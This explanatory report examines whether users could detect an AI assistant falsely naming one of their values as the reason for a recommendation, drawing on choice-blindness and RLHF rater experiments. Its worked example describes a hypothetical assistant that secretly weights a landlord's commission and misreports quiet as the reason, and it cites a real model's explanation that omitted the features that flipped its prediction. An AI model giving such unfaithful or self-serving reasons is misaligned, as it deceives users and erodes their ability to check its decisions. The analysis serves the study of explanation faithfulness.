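# Would users notice if an AI misreported which of their values drove a decision?

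## What it takes to check an AI's claim about your values

When an AI assistant recommends something, it often gives a reason, and the reason is often about the user. It might suggest a hotel because the user likes to walk everywhere, or a pension fund because security matters to them. This report calls such a statement a value claim, meaning a claim that one of the user's own values drove the assistant's decision. Whether a value claim is true is a separate question from whether the recommendation is good. No known experiment has directly tested whether users can tell true value claims from false ones, so the evidence has to come from related work in psychology, human–computer interaction and machine learning.

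In this research, a value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security, independence or care for others. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) takes this definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and distinguishes values from beliefs (what a person holds to be true) and preferences (what a person picks over something else). The study used a 57-item questionnaire, with three items for each of 19 values, to produce a value profile, a record of how important each value is to one person. How well anyone could check a claim about values depends partly on two points from Schwartz (2022), that actions result from trade-offs among competing values, rarely from one value alone, and that people are seldom conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions.

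### A flat and a commission

Take a person who is looking for a flat and cares about quiet, affordability and a short commute, in that order. An assistant gives each flat a score out of 10 on every attribute, multiplies each score by a number for how much that attribute counts, and adds up the results:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a flat's score on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and the flat with the highest total U is chosen. Decision researchers have long described choices this way. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule to study how language models choose between options such as condos that differ in natural light and quiet surroundings.

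The user's weights are 0.5 for quiet, 0.3 for affordability and 0.2 for commute. The assistant weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and puts the remaining 0.6 on the commission that each landlord pays to the assistant's owner, which the user never hears about.

| Flat | Quiet | Affordability | Commute | Commission | Total by the user's weights | Total by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
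| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

Flat C is the best for this user and the least profitable for the owner. The assistant shows only A and B and recommends A "because quiet matters most to you". A leads B by 3.9 points in the assistant's own scoring. Commission adds 4.2 points to that lead and quiet adds 0.2, while affordability and commute together subtract 0.5.

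### Recognition, fit and cause

The user can first check recognition, which means asking whether quiet is what they care about most. The claim passes, since quiet carries half the weight among the user's values. They can also check fit, which means asking whether quiet favours the flat on offer. It does, since A scores 8 for quiet and B scores 6. A also narrowly beats B on the user's full set of weights.

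The remaining question is whether the user's concern for quiet drove the decision, and the claim fails here. Cutting A's quiet score from 8 to 0 lowers the assistant's total for A only to 7.0, still far above B's. Cutting A's commission score from 9 to 2, level with B's, lowers the total to 3.6, so B wins. Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the decision changes, is called a counterfactual test, and it is about the plainest way to define "drove".

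The sentence about quiet is therefore a misreport, meaning a value claim that names something other than what drove the decision. A faithful report names the factors that changed the decision, so here it would have had to mention commission. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on how language models explain refused requests, also treats faithfulness as a question of whether an explanation reflects how a decision came about.

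Philosophers also distinguish fit from cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that favour an act from reasons that motivate it, with an example similar to the flat. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, but the government may have introduced it because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) explains his argument that only a causal link can account for the "because" when we say someone acted because of a reason.

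Users seem to want an AI to tell them what actually caused its choice. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 people in the United States about AI in self-driving cars and kidney allocation. More than half rated truthful explanations of the system's actual decision process as essential or very desirable. This preference may be weaker for choosing a flat, since the same survey found that people cared more about an AI reasoning as they would when the stakes were high. An owner might also reply that the line about quiet was only meant to give the user a good reason to take A. People do sometimes hear "why did you choose this?" as a request for a justification, as Bortolotti (2017) points out in *Stranger than Fiction*. But "I picked this because" is an odd way to introduce a reason that isn't meant to explain the choice.

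Fit is also an easier test to pass than it seems, because the result depends on which options the user sees. If the assistant had shown C, the user would have had reason to doubt the claim, since C is quieter and cheaper than A, and A is better only on commute. The assistant didn't need a special rule to hide C, because it showed only the two flats it had scored highest.

Broad values are even easier to fit to a decision. Quiet is strictly an attribute of flats, and a real value claim might name something broader, such as health or security, which many attributes could serve. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, note that different values can support the same decision and that one value can support opposite decisions. A parent who puts family first can turn down a promotion to be at home with the children, or accept it because the money will help to care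 for them. An assistant that can freely choose both the value and the argument will nearly always find a pair that fits the decision.

### What one decision gives away

All the user learns from the recommendation is that A beat B. Written in terms of the weights, with A's scores minus B's as the multipliers, this amounts to:

2·w(quiet) − 2·w(affordability) − w(commute) + 7·w(commission) > 0

One choice yields only one inequality, and infinitely many sets of weights satisfy it. The user's own weights do, with a left-hand side of 0.2, and so do the assistant's, with 3.9. Putting all the weight on quiet would also satisfy it, as would putting it all on commission.

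A choice of A over C would have been far more informative, because it requires that:

−w(quiet) − w(affordability) + w(commute) + 8·w(commission) > 0

If commission has zero weight, this holds only when commute outweighs quiet and affordability combined, which contradicts the claim that "quiet matters most to you".

Researchers who want to estimate the weights themselves collect many choices. Plunkett and colleagues had each of their models make 50 decisions in each of 100 settings, always between two options that differed on the same five attributes. They then used logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Someone renting a flat sees only a handful of decisions, and the assistant picks which options appear in them. Regression also assigns weights only to recorded attributes, so it would miss the influence of commission, which the listing doesn't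 include.

Some cases are hard to check even with full access to the weights. Suppose the assistant had put 0.4 on quiet, 0.4 on commission, and 0.1 each on affordability and commute. A would still win if either its quiet score or its commission score fell to B's level, but B would win if both did. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* notes that no single factor is necessary when several are each enough, so a test that changes one at a time finds nothing. The line about quiet would then be incomplete, a lesser fault than being wrong, but the user would have no sign of a second reason.

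Misreports of this kind occur in real models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. The model predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and gave occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers kept the occupation the same but changed the person's race from White to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, the prediction flipped. The model's explanation had mentioned neither feature. The researchers chose this example because it was highly misleading, and the paper argues that such explanations generally help people predict a model's behaviour. Because both features changed together, the test shows that occupation alone did not determine the prediction, but not whether race, marital status or both mattered.

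### Error, confabulation and deceit

The misreport about quiet could have come about in several ways. The part of the program that writes explanations may read the weights from a log that dates from last month, before an update gave commission the most weight. That would be an honest error, because the report drew on the right kind of evidence but the evidence was out of date. Or that part may never use the scoring, and instead compose a sentence that suits both the user's value profile and the winning flat. Or the owner may know about the commission and have chosen the wording so that users would not ask.

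The middle case resembles confabulation, in which people sincerely give a reason that was not the real cause. Bortolotti distinguishes confabulation from lying because the person does not intend to deceive, and identifies the fault as telling a story that the relevant evidence does not support. On that view, a confabulated explanation can be true by luck, and it is a misreport only when it is false.

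Bortolotti also imagines a shopper, Sylvia, who picks one of four identical pairs of stockings because she believes it is the brightest, and gives that as her reason. Her belief is false, but she is right that it is why she chose them. An assistant is in the same position if it really does put quiet first but relies on a listing that leaves out the nightclub downstairs. Its report is faithful even though the noise will keep the user awake.

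It is doubtful that a language model can be sincere, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) claims only that model explanations structurally resemble human confabulation. Both give a plausible story that isn't connected to the cause. This can happen in a model because, when a user asks it to explain an answer it has already given, it produces the explanation in a further computation. That computation takes the answer as part of its input, but nothing guarantees that it uses whatever produced the answer.

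In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found that an expert's opinion can strongly affect a model's answers yet rarely be credited in its explanations. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked for the reason behind the answer, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4 percent. The three models with reported shifts are far smaller than commercial assistants, so the percentages may not apply to those assistants. But with a model of any size, if an explanation omits the expert, the transcript alone can't show whether the expert's opinion shaped the explanation without being mentioned or played no part in composing it.

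Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, with an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which may come from outside the system. Shkolnikov's guessing game shows why a false report about the past need not be deceit in this sense. An experimenter tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the software picks every word up to that question by a fixed rule, the model is in the same state in every run. If the software then samples the final reply at random and the numbers differ between runs, the model cannot have settled on a particular number beforehand. It produces the "earlier choice" when it reports it. Similarly, a model may produce a reason for its decision only when the user asks for one.

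The flat-hunter sees the same six words on the screen whether the cause is the stale log, the invented story or the owner's trick. The causes differ in code, records and intentions, which matter a great deal for assigning blame and fixing the problem, but the user can't see these differences. Experts may not do much better. Some developers train models on written principles, and Keswani and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably verify that a principle cited by such a model influenced its decision.

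### What counts as noticing

To notice a misreported value, users must be able to tell false claims from true ones. Suppose researchers show people a mix of true and false claims about their values, and people object to 30 percent of the false ones. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how often the same people object to true ones. If that is also 30 percent, they are objecting at random.

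Psychologists measure this with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among its uses, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. An objection to a false claim is a hit, and an objection to a true claim is a false alarm. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is:

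d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With 30 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms, d′ = −0.52 − (−0.84), or about 0.32. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell true claims from false ones. At 0.32, a person who saw one true and one false claim side by side would pick out the false one about 59 times in 100, while guessing would be right 50 times. Both d′ and this conversion assume that the impressions left by true and by false claims follow bell curves of equal width, which Stanislaw and Todorov warn may not hold.

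A suspicious user can object to many more false claims than this and still be worse at telling them from true ones. Someone who objects to 70 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones has a d′ of about 0.27. A detection rate, the share of manipulated cases that people notice, is therefore hard to interpret alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and then compute an accuracy score.

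The frequency of misreports also matters. If one value claim in ten is false, a user who objects to 30 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones will object to 21 claims in every hundred and be right about 3 of them. Users with that record might reasonably stop objecting.

The flat example shows how hard a fair test would be. A second assistant might use the user's own weights on a day when somebody has already rented C. It would compare A with B, recommend A, and add "because quiet matters most to you". This time the claim would be true, because B would win without A's advantage in quiet. The two assistants' screens would be identical, so d′ for this pair is zero however attentive the user is. To do any better, the user would need something else to go on, such as further decisions, further options or knowledge of who pays the owner.

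### Evidence from people's own choices

Much of the closest evidence comes from experiments without AI, in which participants are given a false statement about their own choice. The best-known effect is choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the choice presented as theirs is not the one they made. They fail to recognize their own choice, even though this is the one check for which they have all the evidence themselves. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people could recall their original choice fairly accurately and still missed the swap. If people overlook false statements about their own choices, there is little reason to expect them to be better at noticing false statements about an AI's choices.

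The analogy may, however, understate or overstate how likely users are to notice a misreport. Participants have no particular reason to distrust a questionnaire, while a flat-hunter may well know that letting sites make their money from commissions. An experiment may also swap only a few answers in a single sitting, whereas someone who uses an assistant for a year could start to see a pattern in its recommendations. But a participant with perfect self-knowledge would catch every swapped answer, because it is false about them. The same self-knowledge would not expose the line about quiet, which is true about the user and false only about the assistant.

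## Surveys that reversed people's moral and political answers

In the first experiment on choice blindness, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to swap in the rejected photograph.

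The researchers dropped two participants who saw how the trick worked. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Swaps between faces that looked very different were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Including what participants reported in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26 percent.

Most participants gave reasons for choosing the face in their hand. Some reasons applied only to that face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. A few applied only to the original choice, such as a compliment on the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photo was not smiling. Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations for unswapped choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. When the researchers described the swap as a hypothetical experiment to participants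 who had noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have caught it.

### The self-transforming survey

People presumably care more about their moral opinions than about which of two strangers is more attractive, and Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried to reverse those opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a two-page survey on a clipboard, with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

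A slip lightly glued to the first page of the survey showed the original statements and covered a reversed set. To reach the second page, participants folded the first over the back of the clipboard, where a patch of stronger glue pulled the slip off the page. When they folded the page back, their ratings were next to the reversed statements. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now appeared to have given a 9 to permitting it, which is equivalent to moving the answer from one end of the scale to the other.

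The experimenter then asked each person to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which were reversed. After each one, the experimenter restated the position as a question ("so you do agree that…?") to make clear what the rating implied.

The researchers excluded neutral ratings, which a reversal leaves unchanged, and cases in which the glue failed. Participants noticed 41 percent of the remaining reversals immediately, and later reports that something had felt wrong brought the figure to 47 percent. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, which is higher than the share of reversals missed partly because most people had two chances to miss one. Those who objected generally said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the survey.

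Participants could have accepted a reversed answer and still argued for their original view. To check for this, three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing each person's original answer, and judged where on the scale the speaker seemed to stand. Their judgements correlated slightly more strongly with the reversed ratings (0.71) than with the unaltered ones (0.59). Counting only cases where all three raters agreed, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

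Participants were more likely to notice a reversal the further their original rating was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of their most extreme answers, the 1s and 9s. Those answers also moved furthest when reversed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of holding a strong view from the effect of seeing a bigger change. Participants' own estimates of how strong their moral opinions were in general made no difference to whether they noticed.

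The general principles in these experiments are the closest to what this report means by values, since they are supposed to hold across many situations. People caught 44 percent of the reversals on principles and 50 percent of those on topical issues, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only politically active people did clearly better on the issues.

### Elections and lasting change

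The same laboratory used the method during the 2010 Swedish general election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked voters to mark their voting intention on a line and then rate 12 policies that divided the left and right coalitions. While each of 113 people filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed a second one that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92 percent accepted a total that put them in the opposing coalition.

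When participants marked their voting intention again, 48 percent counted as open to switching coalitions. That figure includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after, and 6 percent who began undecided and then picked a side. Another 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other, and 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. These are still large shifts for the last weeks of a campaign, and 47 voters in a control group, whose answers were not altered, hardly changed their intentions.

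All of these participants learned about the trick within minutes, so nobody could tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling people. They put 12 political statements on a tablet, moved two of each person's answers across the midpoint, and asked everyone to read the answers back and half of the participants to explain them too. Everyone could press a "change" button at any time, and people corrected about half of the altered answers in both experiments (140 and 232 participants).

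When people filled in a fresh questionnaire minutes later, those who had accepted a false answer had moved towards it by about 17 millimetres more, on a 100-millimetre scale, than those who had corrected theirs. Among people who had also given reasons, the gap was about 26 millimetres. A week later, both gaps had shrunk by roughly 8 millimetres. By then, 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answers, compared with 12 and 17 percent of unaltered answers.

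These comparisons probably overstate the effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they had held with less confidence, and such opinions drift more easily anyway. Comparing all altered answers, corrected or not, with all unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet picked at random which answers to alter. On that comparison, the shift after a week was about 5 millimetres in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Giving reasons made a reliable difference only among the accepted alterations, not across all altered answers. So a false record of someone's opinion can change the opinion, but the average lasting change was small.

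### Voters who kept their vote

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the Swedish election study before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. In Buenos Aires, trained magicians swapped the questionnaires of 56 people, who noticed 40 percent of the altered answers they had to justify. But none of those who had named a candidate switched to the other. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the questions had missed what their political beliefs were really about.

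The researchers also ran an online version, which 3,106 people completed. Participants failed to notice 55 percent of the 4,848 altered answers. Again, the alterations had no clear effect on how people intended to vote. Voting intentions changed for 5 percent of people with altered answers and 3.9 percent of people without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Several things could explain the contrast with Sweden. Argentine politics had split sharply over the outgoing government. Online, participants read that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the other candidate, and none of them added up their own answers. The Swedish researchers also counted a move from certain to undecided as openness to a switch, and asking people which candidate they would vote for may miss that change.

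An American experiment supports the same conclusion as the Argentine one. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience and diplomacy, then moved the more one-sided ratings of 69 participants towards the middle. Participants corrected 12 percent of the altered ratings they had to explain, and 94 percent of them justified an overall score that made them look open-minded. But their ratings of how competent each candidate would be as a leader were as one-sided as a control group's. People can evidently accept a false record of their particular opinions without giving up the larger commitment behind them. In Sweden, too, around half of the people whose vote did not change cited their ideology or past votes.

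In Argentina, government supporters were better at catching changes to their answers about welfare programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better at catching changes about corruption, each camp's central issues. This is encouraging for whether users would notice an AI misreporting their values, since a false statement about something central to a person should be easier to catch than one about a side issue.

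Online participants also rated their confidence in each answer before they had the chance to change it. When they didn't change an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that a separate brain mechanism monitors people's explanations of their own choices. A simpler explanation is that some people had a slight doubt and didn't act on it. Either way, counting only objections understates how much people detect.

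### Why detection rates differ so much

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Share noticed | What counted as noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | Chosen face replaced by the rejected one | 13% | Any sign of it during the swap |
| Hall and colleagues, moral survey | Statement reversed | 41% | Any sign of it on reading the statement |
| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | Answer moved to the other side | 22% | Correcting the answer while explaining it |
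| Strandberg and colleagues, tablet survey | Answer moved to the other side | 48% and 50% | Pressing "change" and giving a new answer |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online survey | Answer moved just past the middle | 45% | Saying yes to a question about changing the answer |
| Strandberg and colleagues, New York | Rating moved towards the middle | 12% | Correcting the rating while explaining it |

Detection rates vary partly because researchers count detection differently. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore and five swaps each. Participants reported 17 percent of the swaps as they happened, and 37.5 percent of participants reported at least one. Including those who mentioned a problem when asked afterwards raised that share to 75 percent. When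 told that one of two groups had seen swapped faces, 81 percent placed themselves in that group. This last figure is the least reliable because anyone who guessed had an even chance of being right.

Vague questions asked afterwards have the opposite weakness, because they can miss people who noticed. In the original face experiment, the researchers would have recorded just one extra detection if they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd. Reports made at the time avoid both problems, but they leave out people who felt uneasy and kept quiet.

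How easily people can object also matters. The tablet survey had a button for changing answers, and the Argentine website asked participants whether they wanted to change each answer. In the Swedish election study, people had to interrupt a conversation with a researcher. Detection was about twice as high in the first two studies as in the Swedish one. The button and the question can't be the whole explanation, though, because the moral survey had neither and people still noticed 41 percent of its reversals.

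The size of the change has a less consistent effect. The New York experiment, which only made people's answers milder, had the lowest rate in the table. But in the Swedish election study, the answers that people corrected had been moved no further on average than the ones they didn't correct.

People's confidence in a particular opinion better predicts whether they will correct it. In the second tablet experiment, people had rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 58 for the ones they accepted. In the Swedish election study, participants' certainty about their politics in general did not predict corrections. People who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers also corrected more answers on the tablet, but the same test did not predict corrections among the 32 participants in Singapore.

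The evidence is mixed on whether people miss changes to their answers because they have forgotten the originals. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how likeable they found 20 faces, and the researchers then moved three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or 40.5 percent. The researchers then told them that some ratings had changed and asked for the originals. Participants gave the false rating less than 3 percent of the time and came within a point of their own about 85 percent of the time. They recalled their rating exactly for 52 percent of the changes they had noticed and 43 percent of those they had missed, a difference that could be due to chance. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, by contrast, found in an experiment with swapped pictures that people often later remembered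 the swapped choice as their own. The warning in the first study may explain the difference, because it gave people a reason to try to recall their real answers.

Whether people notice changes to their answers also depends on what the answers are about. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, altered people's answers about a film of a kidnapping they had just watched, and most of the 54 participants accepted at least some of the changes. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered people's reports of their own past rule-breaking, and participants missed only about 10 percent of the changes. People know what they have done better than they know where they put a mark on a scale, and a claim about someone's values could resemble either kind of record. A person can compare "You always choose the quieter place" with a lifetime of choices,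 whereas "Quiet matters slightly more to you than price" is closer to a mark on a scale.

The Argentine website is a rare case where d′, the measure of discrimination, can be calculated, because participants could also change unaltered answers and did so about 7 percent of the time. With hits at 45 percent and false alarms at 7 percent, d′ is about 1.35. Someone with that score who saw one altered and one unaltered answer side by side would pick out the altered one about 83 percent of the time.

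The calculation is rough, since it pools thousands of people and some of the 7 percent had probably just changed their minds. But it indicates that these participants were fairly good at telling false records from true ones, and that they missed more than half of the false ones largely because they seldom objected to anything. Similarly, nobody in Singapore reported a swap during a trial in which none had happened. By contrast, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite error in *The right face at the wrong place*, where participants confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong movement.

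### Wrong about the choice or wrong about the reason

The Lund researchers see their work as a study of explanation as well as attention. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue the research of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't report what caused their behaviour. Some philosophers think that this treats two different mistakes as one.

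One objection is that choice blindness shows that people can lose track of their choices, but is little evidence of whether they understand the reasons for choices they do keep track of. Suppose a diner orders the fish because the waiter recommended it, but says she felt like something light. This is ordinary confabulation, because she knows what she ordered but is wrong about why. If she instead orders the fish, is served chicken, and explains why she chose the chicken, her first mistake is about what she ordered.

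The objection also holds that the diner, on seeing the chicken and believing that she ordered it, may have come to prefer it. Her reasons for preferring it would then be honest, and her only error would be to think she had preferred it all along. The tablet experiments offer some support for this, since many people still held the new opinion a week later. Other results count against it. In Singapore the swaps also changed how attractive people found the faces, but the effect was gone after about two weeks. And people who had left a false rating of a face uncorrected could usually recover their own once they knew to look for it.

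The strength of the objection depends on what the experimenter asked. In the face experiment, the experimenter asked people why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen, so any reason they gave for choosing it had to be false. In the tablet survey, the experimenter asked "Why do you agree with that statement?" Someone whose opinion had just shifted could answer truthfully, because the question was about their present opinion. The political experiments are therefore good evidence that opinions are easy to change, but weaker evidence that people misreport causes.

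The objection also applies to a broader possibility raised by Johansson and colleagues, that people confabulate most of the time. They noticed that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices sounded alike, but a true explanation can sound like a false one. The similarity does mean that a listener can't tell true explanations from false ones by how confident or detailed they are, and a user reading an AI's explanation is in the same position.

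### From one's own answers to an AI's decision

The researchers in these experiments misled every participant about a record of their own answer, which participants could compare with their memory and present opinion. A user has no such memory of an assistant's decision. In a 2026 experiment closer to the AI case, raters defended AI responses they had rejected, but the researchers were still misleading people about their own choices.

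People in the surveys were more likely to notice a change when they were confident in the particular opinion or when the change touched the issues they cared about most. Both factors would help a user whose assistant gets the value itself wrong. A committed saver would probably object if an assistant said that luxury mattered most to them, although the missed reversals of extreme answers suggest that some would not. The line about quiet gets the value right, so neither factor would help there.

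An assistant's user can object more easily than the survey participants could. Participants were shown the altered answers as their own, so objecting meant admitting a mistake, and most of those who objected did admit one. The user has no earlier answer to defend and can blame the assistant for the error. If the survey participants missed so many changes because they were reluctant to object, users might catch more false claims, but they might also object to more true ones.

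A false claim may change the user who accepts it. Survey participants who accepted a false answer tended to move towards it, and those who argued for it moved further. Someone who tells a partner "we took this one because quiet matters most to me" is arguing for the claim in much the same way. If their values shifted to fit it, the next claim of that kind would be harder to catch. However, the lasting shifts in the surveys were small on average and involved opinions about policies, which are probably easier to change than values.

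Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had known to look for them. A warning would help the flat-hunter less, because the participants saw both faces when they chose, whereas the flat-hunter never sees the commission that determined the recommendation.

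## Raters who defended AI responses they had rejected

Developers often train a language model by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use many of these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which response people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

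The method relies on each recorded choice being the one the rater made. An experiment from March 2026 used the choice-blindness technique to test whether raters would notice when the recorded choice wasn't theirs.

### What the raters wrote

Fifty people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of their choices, they had to justify the decision on a new page. The page showed only one response, with no A or B label to remind them which it was, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four of these ten pages, it was the response they had rejected.

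Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none of their four. An objection counted only if the rater wrote that the response shown was not the one they had picked. Language models then sorted the raters' justifications by which response each one fit.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
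| Fits the response the rater chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praises detail about Columbus's aims |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 | 21% | Praises a clear list of steps |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The rater who praised the list of steps was clearly defending the rejected response, because the chosen one had no list. But only about a fifth of the justifications were like this. The rater who wrote about Columbus was describing a response no longer on the screen. Such raters may have barely looked at the page, or they may have seen the wrong response and written about the right one anyway.

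The 9 percent detection rate depends heavily on the coding rule. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) counted a swap as noticed if the participant's explanation clearly referred to the original choice. By that rule, up to 87 of the 200 swaps here (43.5 percent) might count as noticed, which is close to the rates in the moral and political surveys.

### Near ties and silent doubts

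The raters agreed with the choices recorded in the dataset only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Some raters may have been careless, but many of the pairs were probably close to ties. Even Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original labellers only about 63 percent of the time.

People also contradict their own judgements of AI responses when nobody has tampered with those judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance.

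Some of these answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people asked for an opinion will often give one they don't hold. On their account, the signs of a genuine preference are that it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. If a rater picked a response more or less at random, swapping it for the rejected one misrecords the choice but doesn't misstate anything the rater cared about.

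Other raters may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Some people did not object during the task but described the swap when asked afterwards. Grassi and colleagues tested this directly in two computer experiments with 64 people, who chose between photographs or faces and saw eight swaps each. Participants reported a little over half of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped, they identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported (65.5 percent). Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise.

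Several participants kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. So a fluent defence of a choice someone didn't make doesn't prove that they were fooled.

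Two-thirds may be too high an estimate of the share of silent raters in the AI experiment who noticed. Participants could identify 83 percent of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs but only 29 percent when they were faces, and short texts on the same subject may be as easy to confuse as strangers' faces. However, these raters had a reason to keep quiet that laboratory volunteers lack, because they needed an approval rating of at least 95 percent to take part. People who depend on such a rating may prefer not to dispute what the page shows.

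Whether a rater missed the error or kept quiet about it doesn't affect training, because the wrong choice stays in the data. The distinction matters more when an assistant misstates a user's values, because a user with unspoken doubts can still ignore the recommendation.

### Values that matter more than a taste in answers

People probably hold their values more firmly than their opinions of two chatbot replies, and they tend to notice changes to firm opinions more often. In the Argentine web survey, Rieznik and colleagues found that people caught about 25 percent of changes to their answers when they had only weakly agreed or disagreed, and over 40 percentage points more when their answers were at the extremes. As in the Swedish moral survey, though, the experiment also changed the strongest answers the most.

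Confidence may affect whether people speak up more than whether they notice. In the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on a nine-point scale raised the odds of reporting a swap by roughly 50 percent for photographs and 70 percent for faces, but had little or no effect on whether people could identify the swap later. Personal importance also made little difference in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, where 87 adolescents noticed 11.1 percent of swaps at the time when the choice was highly relevant to them and 9.5 percent when it was not.

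The 9 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would catch a false statement about a value they have lived by for years. It may be a better estimate of how often they would catch a false statement about which of two closely matched values ranks higher. Caution is also warranted because Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters' answers to be least stable on open-ended questions about values, such as whether a response is politically neutral.

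### Models told they had chosen the other response

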